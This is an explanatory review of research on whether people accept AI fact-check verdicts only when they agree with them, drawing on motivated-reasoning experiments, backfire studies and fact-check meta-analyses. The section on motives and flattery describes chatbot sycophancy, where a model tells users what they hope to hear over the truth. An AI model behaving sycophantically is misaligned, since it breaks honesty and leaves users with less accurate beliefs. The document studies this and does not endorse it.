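# Do Users Accept AI Verdicts Only When They Agree With Them?

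## What it means to accept a verdict

Many people now ask chatbots whether political claims are true. Suppose a Democratic voter in the United States asks whether health insurance premiums, within two years of the signing of Obamacare, were rising more slowly than at any time in the previous fifty years. The claim makes the voter's party look good, and the voter thinks it is probably true. The chatbot correctly replies that it is false. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, took this claim and fifteen others from fact-checking websites for experiments on how Americans revise their political beliefs.

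A user who is disappointed by an AI's verdict has not necessarily rejected it. They may be annoyed, call the chatbot untrustworthy, never open it again, and still come away much less sure of what they believed. Anecdotes about disappointed users therefore don't settle the common suspicion that people believe an AI when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it doesn't. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Has a Problem*, for example, described Donald Trump supporters on the social network X who were disappointed that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, would not reaffirm their beliefs. Such encounters are common enough to matter. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025.

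A verdict is a judgement, by a person, an organisation or an AI, that a claim is true, false or unverifiable. Experimenters can make a chatbot give one every time, as He, Horne and Nevo (2026) did in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* by instructing theirs to begin with the label True, False or Unverifiable. Outside the laboratory, chatbots don't always give a clear verdict. Wack and Warren had a language model sort Grok's replies to people who asked whether a post on X was true. Of the 24,439 posts that got an answer, 20.0% got a mixed one, and for 2.1% Grok declined to judge. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that in September 2026 the Trump administration's America.gov chatbot answered some users who asked who won the 2020 presidential election and refused to answer others. A refusal leaves the user no verdict to accept or reject. A mixed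 answer has no clear direction, so it is hard to say what would count as a user's belief moving toward it.

### What studies measure

The most direct measure is change in belief. Tappin and colleagues asked participants to rate each claim on a slider from 0 ("certainly false") to 100 ("certainly true"), showed them the word TRUE or FALSE, and later asked for a second rating. Strictly, acceptance is how far the user's rating moves toward the verdict. To measure something similar, He and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a headline on a five-point scale before and after at least one exchange with the chatbot.

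A person's final belief is different from how much their belief changed. Someone who starts out nearly certain that a claim is true and ends up fairly confident still disagrees with the verdict "false", even though the verdict weakened their belief. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a note on how to test for political bias in reasoning, makes this point against studies that treat a failure to "change their mind" as proof of bias. A person can weigh unwelcome evidence fairly and still hold a weaker version of their old view, because they already had strong reasons for it. Sometimes belief does not change at all, as in 22.1% of cases in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment that measured both which side people took and how strongly they held it.

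Other studies ask people to rate the message, but these ratings can be a poor measure of whether people accept it. In a 1987 experiment that Tappin and colleagues recount, the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people research that linked heavy coffee drinking among women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research as less credible than men did, or women who drank little. Yet they moved their estimates of their own risk substantially toward what the research implied. If Kunda had collected only the credibility ratings, these women would have seemed simply to resist the research.

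Trust in a source can likewise diverge from belief in what it says. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement lower than any other for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. Across all versions, participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. With roughly fifty people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. The topics were also matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so changing one's mind about them is not the same as accepting a factual verdict. Still, how participants rated a version was a poor guide to how often they changed their opinions.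 *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar result. Conversations in which a chatbot took a stance users did not expect from its political identity reduced polarisation, but also lowered trust in AI.

Three further outcomes concern what people do, or expect to do:

- **Choice of source.** In their second study, He and colleagues let participants pick between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. A user who always picks the friendly one may meet few unwelcome verdicts, so selection can happen before there is anything to accept.
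- **Willingness to share.** The experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) put 2,159 people into separate groups, as PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes. One group judged whether headlines were accurate and the other said whether they would share them. That keeps the two outcomes clean, at the price of not knowing whether the same person would believe a correction and share the headline anyway.
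- **Intention to return.** In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a model that affirmed them put their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than those who had talked to a model that did not. A product team would care about that number, but it carries no information about whether anyone's belief became more accurate.

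People who really change a belief may not fully change the attitudes it shaped. *Is Resistance Futile?*, by Szewach, Reifler and Oscarsson, describes experiments in which the political scientist Emily Thorson corrected false information that participants had just read. Their beliefs recovered, but the false information still affected their attitudes. Similarly, the Democratic voter could fully accept that the premium claim is false and like Obamacare exactly as much as before. The voter would still have accepted the verdict, because it was only about premiums.

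### Congenial to a belief or to a party

Researchers call a verdict congenial if it fits what the user already believes or if it helps the user's party. An uncongenial verdict conflicts with the belief or hurts the party. The two senses often coincide, because partisans tend to believe claims that favour their side, but they don't have to.

Another Democrat might have always doubted the premium claim and put it at 20 out of 100. A verdict of "False" is bad news for this person's party but fits their belief. Tappin and colleagues would class the verdict as unfavourable, because their rule uses only the participant's preferred party, the party the claim helps, and whether the verdict is TRUE or FALSE. If this Democrat then drops from 20 to 15, a study that sorts by party would count the change as accepting an unwelcome verdict, while one that sorts by prior belief would count it as agreeing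 with a verdict that fits what the person already thought.

The distinction matters most when researchers want to explain why people resist. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In one, the experimenter describes identical methods as having reached a conclusion that either suits or offends the participant's politics. In the other, the experimenter presents identical information as endorsed by a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs aim to vary only the political motive, but they also vary other things, most obviously prior belief. A conclusion that offends a partisan usually also contradicts what that partisan has read and heard for years. So a gap between welcome and unwelcome verdicts can be real without party loyalty being its cause.

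### Selective acceptance and its two claims

Score every change of belief as positive if it goes toward the verdict and negative if it goes away from it. Let A_c be the average movement toward congenial verdicts and A_u the average movement toward uncongenial ones. Selective acceptance is the difference:

S = A_c − A_u

The strict claim, that people accept AI verdicts *only* when they agree with them, requires A_u to be zero or negative while welcome verdicts still move people. A negative A_u would be a backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more. The weak claim, that people accept welcome verdicts *more*, requires only that A_c be greater than A_u.

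The weak claim is easily mistaken for the strict one. Suppose welcome verdicts move people by 12 points on average and unwelcome ones by 8. Then S is 4 and the weak claim is true, but the strict claim is false because unwelcome verdicts are still two-thirds as effective as welcome ones. A headline saying that users are biased toward answers they like would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly conclude that correcting people is useless.

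Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. An A_u of zero could mean that no users moved, or that half moved ten points toward the verdict and half moved ten points away. Telling these cases apart requires each user's individual change.

### A worked example

Put the first Democratic voter's belief in the premium claim at 80. Suppose that after the verdict "true" it would rise to 85, and after "false" it would fall to 55. (No experiment can observe both in the same person for the same claim at the same moment, so real studies average over many people and claims.)

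| | After "true" | After "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Final belief in the claim | 85 | 55 |
| Final agreement with the verdict | 85 | 45 |
| Points moved toward the verdict | 5 | 25 |
| Room available to move | 20 | 80 |
| Share of that room used | 25% | 31% |

Judged by final belief, this voter looks thoroughly selective. Their agreement is 85 when the verdict is welcome and 45 when it isn't, and they still end up on the "true" side of the scale after hearing "false". Nearly all of this apparent selectivity was there before the chatbot answered. Judged by movement, the voter responded more to the unwelcome verdict. It shifted them five times as far, which makes S equal to −20, and covered a slightly larger share of the distance they could have moved.

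The two ways of counting movement agree here, but they don't always. A voter who starts at 90 and goes to 95 after "true" but to 80 after "false" has moved 5 points for the welcome verdict and 10 for the unwelcome one, so S is negative in points. As a share of the room available, the same moves are 50% and 11%, so S is strongly positive. Raw points give more weight to the verdict with more room to move, while shares make small steps near the end of the scale look large. An impartial reader won't always score zero, either. Someone at 80 who applied Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) to a source that is right two times in three would go up to about 89 or down to about 67, which makes S about −4 in points. A study that reports only one of these measures should at least report where people started.

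A participant who has already answered 100 cannot move toward a verdict of TRUE, so it makes no sense to count that as zero acceptance. Tappin and colleagues dropped such cases, which made up 254 ratings in their first study, or about 3%. Coarse scales make the problem worse because more participants start at the top of a five-point scale, where they have no room to move up.

Drift is a subtler problem. When people rate the same claim twice, extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones, whatever happens in between. If a voter first rates a claim at 80, drift toward the middle looks like acceptance of a "false" verdict or resistance to a "true" one, so it can make people seem less selective than they are. Tappin and colleagues reran their first study with the verdicts hidden and found that drift could not explain their main result. A study of chatbots cannot rule drift out without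 a comparison group that sees no verdict.

### Motives, machines and flattery

Researchers often use three ideas to explain how users respond to verdicts. One is motivated reasoning, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* as the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Szewach and colleagues trace the idea to a 1990 paper by Kunda, who held that all reasoning has a goal, sometimes accuracy and sometimes a particular answer. When users want a particular answer more than an accurate one, S should be positive.

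The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective and accurate than people. S. Shyam Sundar, the communication researcher who introduced the idea, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2026) that people think of machines as unbiased and unable to gossip behind their backs. If people apply this shortcut to political claims, the Democratic voter may accept a verdict of "false" more easily from a chatbot than from a newspaper they suspect of favouring Republicans, and A_u should rise.

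Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or validate them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in different ways, from agreement with factual errors to support for the user's side in a personal conflict. A sycophantic chatbot that noticed which answer the voter was hoping for would have called the premium claim true. The voter's belief might then have gone from 80 to 85, and there would have been no reaction to an unwelcome verdict to measure.

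## Early experiments on unwelcome evidence, 1979 to 2010

The idea that people reject facts they don't like owes a lot to an experiment with 48 Stanford students who held firm views on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, predicted that two opposed groups who read the same mixed evidence would end up further apart, because each would accept the findings it liked at face value and criticize the rest.

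### The same studies, opposite conclusions

Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their view. Then they read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies, rated the study's quality, and reported their change of view again.

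Both groups preferred the study they agreed with. Supporters gave the one that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The reported changes of view are more revealing. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint them in an appendix. Positive numbers mean that students said they had become more favourable to the death penalty:

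| What students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it doesn't deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms: it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms: it doesn't deter | +0.7 | −0.8 |

The card with only the result is the closest thing to a verdict in this experiment, and both groups said they had moved toward the result it gave. Unwelcome results moved them about half as far as welcome ones, which fits the weak claim of selective acceptance and contradicts the strict one. After they had also read the methods and criticisms, each group instead reported moving toward its own side, whichever study it had read. The experiment became famous for the total shifts across the two studies, which supporters put at 1.5 points in favour and opponents at 1.7 points against.

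Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, which people may not judge well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in self-reported attitude change on capital punishment, and Guess and Coppock found stronger polarisation on the same kind of measure among 118 people online. Researchers who compared attitudes before and after found polarisation much less often. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence does occur but is infrequent.

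Guess and Coppock object instead that everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show the evidence's effect. When they randomly assigned people different mixtures, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even real polarisation need not be a sign of bias.

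### News that both sides found hostile

Partisans often complain that journalists are against them, which is surprising if they see support for their views in mixed evidence, since balanced news should then please them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, first looked for this in a telephone survey of 160 registered voters, three days before the 1980 US presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate.

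The voters may have seen different news, so the researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network television about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon and Israel's responsibility for it. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7.

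Some of the gap came from different standards. People who think the truth is all on one side will find an even-handed report unfair, even if they agree with everyone else about its content. But the students also disagreed about what the coverage contained. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. When Vallone and colleagues controlled for these differences in perceived content, the two groups still disagreed about bias, so both explanations seem to hold.

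Researchers now call this the hostile media effect, and it doesn't always appear. Vallone and colleagues did not find it in pilot studies that used articles about the 1980 candidates, which they ran after the election, when few participants still cared. In the main study, they measured what viewers thought of the news but did not report whether it changed anyone's beliefs about the massacre, so the study is evidence about the reputation of a source and only indirectly about acceptance.

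### How a wanted conclusion can shape reasoning

These results did not settle why people judge evidence this way. Psychologists had argued for years over whether motives played a part or prior beliefs alone could explain it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, responded by explaining how a motive could work through ordinary thinking.

Kunda argued that people with an accuracy goal use the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal, who want a particular answer, use the memories and rules most likely to produce it. For example, a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall more successes than failures, and then build a theory about why their personality suits university. The student feels objective and doesn't notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different answer.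 Szewach and colleagues point out that political scientists later used "motivated reasoning" to mean only reasoning with a directional goal.

According to Kunda, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". She argued that they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often have to accept the conclusion they didn't want. Wanting to be accurate can also weaken bias. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, but only if they expected this before they saw the information. This suggests that the expectation changed how they took the information in.

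In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge looked for the separate steps of directional reasoning in two laboratory experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The arguments were about gun control and affirmative action and came from real parties and pressure groups. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told participants to be even-handed, and said that participants would have to explain the issue to other students.

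The first step was selective search. Participants saw only which group had supplied each of sixteen arguments, and could open eight of them. Those in the top third on a political knowledge quiz chose like-minded sources 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

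The next task tested whether participants scrutinized opposing arguments more harshly. They rated four arguments for and four against on the other issue, and generally rated the ones they agreed with as stronger. A hidden timer showed that they also spent an average of a second or two longer on the ones they disagreed with, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with more knowledge or stronger feelings spent 25–50% longer reading those arguments.

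In the second experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments, which showed how they used the extra time. They wrote more about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was critical. Some brought up new facts or attacked the evidence, but a good number just said they disliked the argument.

Unlike Lord and colleagues, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes directly, with the same six questions before and after each task. They then checked whether people's attitudes had become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Among the most knowledgeable third, attitudes to affirmative action became about 27% more extreme after the rating task. Participants who had judged the arguments most one-sidedly also polarised, but the more even-handed ones did not. Attitudes mostly stayed the same among the least knowledgeable participants and those with weak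 feelings.

This is much better evidence that attitudes can harden, but it doesn't show how people respond to a verdict on a factual claim. Participants were responding to campaigners' arguments about policy, and nobody told them that something they believed was false. Someone who is reasonably wary of a pressure group's arguments might still believe a fact-checker.

### A correction that seemed to backfire

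Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, came closer to testing how people respond to verdicts. They had undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news stories in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students read a version that also included a correction.

In the first experiment, 130 students in autumn 2005 read about a speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some also read a correction describing a CIA report that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons, and no programme to make them, when the United States invaded. Students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had had both stockpiles and a programme, but had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 64%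 of those who saw it. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect and attributed it to counterargument. People who argue hard enough against an unwelcome paragraph may think of so many reasons for their original view that they become surer of it. Nyhan and Reifler pointed out that distrust of the media alone would lead people to ignore a correction, not to become surer of the view it contradicted.

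The first result rests on only 33 conservatives, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages a lot. The follow-up experiments in spring 2006, with 197 students, were mixed:

- **Tax cuts.** A correction to Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired too. Agreement among conservatives was 36% without it and 67% with it.
- **Iraq again.** With a shorter story and a simpler question, the correction worked. Conservatives who read it were more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that Republican leaders had by then moved away from the weapons argument, that conservatives cared less about the war, or that the new wording left less to argue with.
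- **Stem cells.** A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and centrists. It had no detectable effect on liberals, the group most likely to want to believe the claim, but it didn't backfire.

In these follow-ups, Nyhan and Reifler also randomly attributed the stories to the *New York Times* or Fox News, and found no sign that the source mattered. But they changed only the name at the top of the story, so participants may not have paid it much attention. Political knowledge also made no detectable difference to the corrections' effects, which fits poorly with Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable people are the most biased.

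Nyhan and Reifler's experiments are the only ones described here that measured belief in a specific factual claim after a correction. The two researchers compared groups rather than the same people before and after the correction, because they worried that people who had already given one answer would stick to it.

The backfire effect appeared in two of the five experiments the pair ran (the fifth appears only in a footnote in the 2010 paper), and later studies have rarely found it. People soon exaggerated the original finding. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that people took it to mean that all corrections are counterproductive. ABC News told its audience that people faced with unwelcome facts either ignore or twist them.

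### What the early picture predicts for AI verdicts

Suppose the Democratic voter who half-believes the claim about insurance premiums asks a chatbot whether it is true. If directional reasoning is at work, the voter should take "true" at face value but respond to "false" by looking for a flaw in the answer or a reason to discount the chatbot. Those reasons could include the mistakes chatbots make or the possible political leanings of the companies that build them. Welcome verdicts should therefore change people's beliefs more than unwelcome ones (A_c greater than A_u), with the widest gap among people who feel strongly.

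These studies imply different degrees of resistance. On Kunda's account, the voter needs a respectable excuse to reject a verdict, so a clear, well-supported one should still move them somewhat, and A_u should stay above zero. If the first Iraq result were typical, A_u would be negative, and a chatbot that corrected people would make their beliefs less accurate.

The 1979 figures also tentatively suggest that people would resist a bare "false" less than one with several paragraphs of reasons, because the reasons give them something to attack. If so, a chatbot's explanations could widen the gap between how readily users accept welcome and unwelcome verdicts.

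Users might accept unwelcome verdicts more readily from an AI they see as neutral, because they would have one less excuse to dismiss them. But Vallone and colleagues suspected that even the most impartial referees and arbitrators would face accusations of bias from the people they judge. If the same is true of chatbots, users may stop seeing one as neutral once it has told them they are wrong.

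## Larger tests of fact-checks, 2016 to 2024

After Nyhan and Reifler reported their backfire effect, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for more backfires and found none. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading claims on 52 issues, including polarised issues where a backfire seemed most likely. The claims came from politicians of both parties and included Bush's statement about Iraqi weapons, whose correction had produced the original backfire.

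People's responses to corrections still varied with their politics. Wood and Porter, discussing their early results with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), said that people across the political spectrum would move at least part of the way with a correction, but were especially happy to adopt one that contradicted the other side. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, their later paper with Nyhan and Reifler on corrections of Donald Trump, reports that people's responses depended on their ideology on about 80% of the 52 issues. The search for backfire therefore produced strong evidence against the strict claim, that unwelcome verdicts don't move people at all, and in favour of the weak one.

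Perhaps the participants had too little stake in obscure claims to argue with the corrections, or knew too little to rebut them. Nyhan and colleagues designed two experiments with this possibility in mind and ran them at the height of the 2016 presidential campaign.

### Correcting a candidate in mid-campaign

The first experiment followed Trump's speech accepting the Republican nomination, in which he described a country overrun by crime. Nyhan and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of five articles:

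- a piece about birdwatching
- a news story that summarised Trump's claims
- the same story with a fact-check, which cited official estimates that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991
- the story and fact-check, followed by a denial from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who questioned the statistics
- all of this plus Manafort's suggestion that the FBI was untrustworthy, because it had not recommended indicting Hillary Clinton

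The researchers ran the second test on the night of the first debate between Trump and Clinton, with people they had encouraged to watch. Trump had talked about factory jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. According to the fact-check, unemployment had fallen in both states and each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year.

Both fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, and the one about crime still worked when Manafort's attack immediately followed it. This result counts against the counterargument theory of backfire. Taber and Lodge's participants had to think up their own objections to arguments they disliked, whereas these Trump supporters were given an objection by their own side, and it didn't cancel the correction.

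The fact-checks challenged Trump less directly than a chatbot would if it had to label his claims true or false. Trump had spoken of an "epidemic" of violent crime without saying outright that crime had gone up, so a supporter could accept that homicide had halved since 1991 and still think he was right about the present. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this looseness and point out that journalists' fact-checks often address what a listener might infer rather than the literal words.

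### Accepting the fact and keeping the candidate

Neither fact-check had a measurable effect on what people thought of Trump or Clinton. This is unsurprising, since a voter who backs a candidate because of immigration or taxes has little reason to reconsider after one correction of a misleading remark about jobs in Ohio.

People can also accept a fact and then explain it in a way that suits their side. For example, conservatives who learn that violent crime has fallen might credit tougher policing and longer sentences. Nyhan and colleagues cite Gaines and others (2007), who found that Democrats and Republicans both kept their beliefs about the Iraq war fairly accurate as it went on, but interpreted the same facts along party lines. They also cite Khanna and Sood (2018), who found that people offered money for correct answers gave more of them, but also thought the study less fair.

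This gap between factual belief and political attitude explains some of the pessimism about fact-checking. DW Akademie's critical review *Does fact-checking actually work?* warns against expecting fact-checks alone to bring polarised audiences together or make partisan voters compromise. That seems right, but a voter can fully accept a verdict and still support the same candidate.

### What the averages contain

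Meta-analyses combine many experiments into one estimate, often expressed as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants, and got *d* = 0.29. On a 0–100 slider with a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be a shift of about nine points.

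The effect was weaker when a fact-check rated how true a claim was on a "truth scale", when it refuted only part of the claim, and when the claim came from an election campaign. Chatbots may often refute only part of a claim, given that Grok gave mixed answers to a fifth of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

Walter and colleagues say that fact-checks can strengthen existing convictions, but that their ability to correct people who hold the false belief is "significantly limited" (quoted in Chan and Albarracín, 2025, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*). Unwelcome corrections can still have some effect, but it is presumably smaller than 0.29, since that figure covers both welcome and unwelcome corrections.

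The reply is part of a dispute over a second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023), which concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. Its first estimate was d = 0.19, from 205 effect sizes and 60,861 participants. After Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding mistakes, the estimate fell to 0.11. Neither figure differed significantly from zero.

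The problem is that Chan and Albarracín's average offset the false belief a correction removed against the false belief it left behind. Simmons (2025), in *[127] Meaningless Means #4*, illustrates this with an invented study in which people read fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID. Suppose that average belief is 20 out of 100 among people who never saw the evidence, 60 among people who saw it, and 40 among people who saw it and then a correction. The correction removed 20 points of false belief and left 20 behind. Chan and Albarracín counted the first number as positive and the second as negative, so a correction that removed half of the added belief would score zero. Simmons compares this to telling a dieter who lost five of the ten pounds they wanted to lose that the diet had no effect.

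Simmons separated the effect of corrections from the false belief that remained after them, and found d = 0.48 for the first and d = −0.39 for the second in the corrected data. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracín used a different statistical model and estimated the correction effect at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons advises against citing any of these numbers because the studies are too different for an average to mean much.

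Chan and Albarracín reply that they never said corrections had no effect. They had asked whether corrections wipe out a false belief, and mainly wanted to know what makes them work better or worse. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so pooling let them use more of the data. They also see signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, which would make 0.39 too high. That is a good reason to distrust the size of the effect, but averaging it with the other quantity is a poor remedy, because a bias in the opposite direction may make the pooled data look more balanced without showing how far corrections move people.

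Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and got the same main results, with some discrepancies in further checks and less evidence of publication bias. Rerunning the analysis can't show whether it made sense to pool the studies. Other papers had meanwhile repeated the pessimistic reading, though the two sides disagree about how many. Of 52 papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

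For acceptance, which is about how far a belief moves, the correction effect is the relevant number, and it is clearly positive.

### Attitude fit and polarised issues

On Chan and Albarracín's pooled measure, detailed corrections did better, as did corrections on topics that people probably already knew about. The finding on detail goes against the hint from the 1979 death penalty experiment that explanations mostly give people something to attack. False claims about invented cases were easier to correct than those about real ones.

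Corrections worked less well on politically polarised issues, as motivated reasoning would predict. But this compares whole studies, and an experiment about a fictitious firefighter differs from one about climate change in many ways besides politics. A verdict on a polarised issue is also not unwelcome to everyone, since a correction about climate change annoys some people and pleases others.

The data were barely enough to test whether people accepted corrections more readily when these suited their attitudes. Only about six of the 205 original effect sizes came from such congenial corrections, all from two papers. In the paper by Ecker, Sze and Andreotta, with groups of 91 to 115 people, congenial corrections had effects of 0.71 and 1.09, and uncongenial ones 0.66 and 0.73. In the paper by Ecker and Ang, with groups of 40, effects ranged from −1.71 to 4.41. The −1.71 came from right-wing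 participants who read an uncongenial correction, and looks like a backfire. It would be unwise to rely on this result when the effects vary so much, especially as Chan and Albarracín later revised parts of the dataset.

### Labels for people who distrust the labellers

A fact-checker's reputation might matter more than the content of the correction. Many American conservatives think fact-checkers favour the left, so researchers worried that warning labels on social media would not work on the people who see the most false news, or would even provoke them.

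In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) first measured distrust by asking 1,000 social media users eight questions, such as how often they thought they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. The answers predicted who would choose to see warning labels in a later task. People further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. This distrust is evidently not just a product of ignorance, since the gap in trust between Republicans and Democrats was wider among people who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically or were better at using the web, according to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

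Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Participants judged whether headlines were accurate in ten experiments and said whether they would share them in the other eleven. Each person saw 12, 24 or 36 headlines, some true and some false, from collections that included stories favourable to each party. Participants were randomly assigned to see either no labels or a fact-checker's warning on most of the false headlines. Sixteen of the experiments were spread over eight recruitment platforms, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual pool of participants.

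| Reduction for labelled false headlines | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share | 24.6% | 16.7% |

These percentages are relative to average belief among people who saw no labels. If that average were 40 on a 100-point scale, labels would lower it to about 29 overall and about 35 among the distrustful. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that the labels worked even in the least trusting quarter of participants, with no sign of a backfire.

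Verdicts therefore still affect distrustful people, but less strongly. In this group, the effect on belief was a little under half its overall size, and the effect on sharing was about two-thirds of its overall size. Martel and Rand couldn't assign trust at random, so some other trait of distrustful people may account for part of the difference.

The 12.9% also does not isolate the effect of unwelcome verdicts, because it comes from people who distrust the source, and the false headlines they saw included some that favoured the other party. A distrustful Republican may have welcomed a warning on a story that flattered Democrats. Estimating A_u, the average movement toward uncongenial verdicts, would require using only the labels that hurt each participant's own side.

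Martel and Rand offer five explanations for why people heed a source they say they distrust:

- They can recognise that a particular headline is false and remain sceptical of fact-checkers in general.
- They may worry about their reputation if they share something that carries a warning. This fits sharing better than private belief.
- Republicans may express distrust mainly to show which side they are on, which researchers call expressive responding.
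- They may trust fact-checkers' skill but object to which stories they pick.
- The warning may prompt them to look at the headline again and notice other signs that it is false.

If people object mostly to which stories fact-checkers pick, chatbots have an advantage because the user picks the claim. If much of the stated distrust is expressive, polls in which people call AI biased could also make them seem less willing to believe it than they are. And if a warning works by making people reconsider a claim, they may agree with the verdict without deferring to its source. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

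### How much selectivity remains

The Trump experiments and the tests on 52 issues make the strict claim very hard to defend as a general description of how people respond to fact-checks, though some group may still refuse to change its mind on some issue.

The weak claim has better support, but nobody has established how large the effect is. Wood and Porter's 80% is the share of issues on which ideology mattered and doesn't measure how much it mattered on each. Nyhan and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Nyhan and Reifler that found people were no more accepting of fact-checks when they were congenial, while Walter and colleagues' conclusion suggests that they are. Part of any difference between partisans could also come from their prior beliefs, a problem Tappin and colleagues raised about earlier designs.

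Research on how people judge news shows that final beliefs can be misleading. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics (d = 0.78), but found no evidence that political fit affected how well they told true news from false. A partisan may rate all unwelcome news lower, whether true or false, and still rate the true stories above the false ones. Their low belief in an unwelcome true story might look like a refusal to face facts, when they are just more sceptical of all unwelcome news.

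### From the survey to real life

Most of this evidence comes from people who answered questions soon after they read a correction. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* followed people over several weeks, using statements about the Olympics, and cites earlier research in which the effects of corrections often decayed within days or weeks. Nyhan (2021) similarly concludes from his review of the backfire literature that corrections usually help at first, but that the benefit often fades or politicians and the media drown it out with claims that people would rather believe. False beliefs can therefore survive for years even if people accept corrections when they see them. If the effects of unwelcome corrections fade faster than those of welcome ones, people will also look more selective a month later than they did right after reading them.

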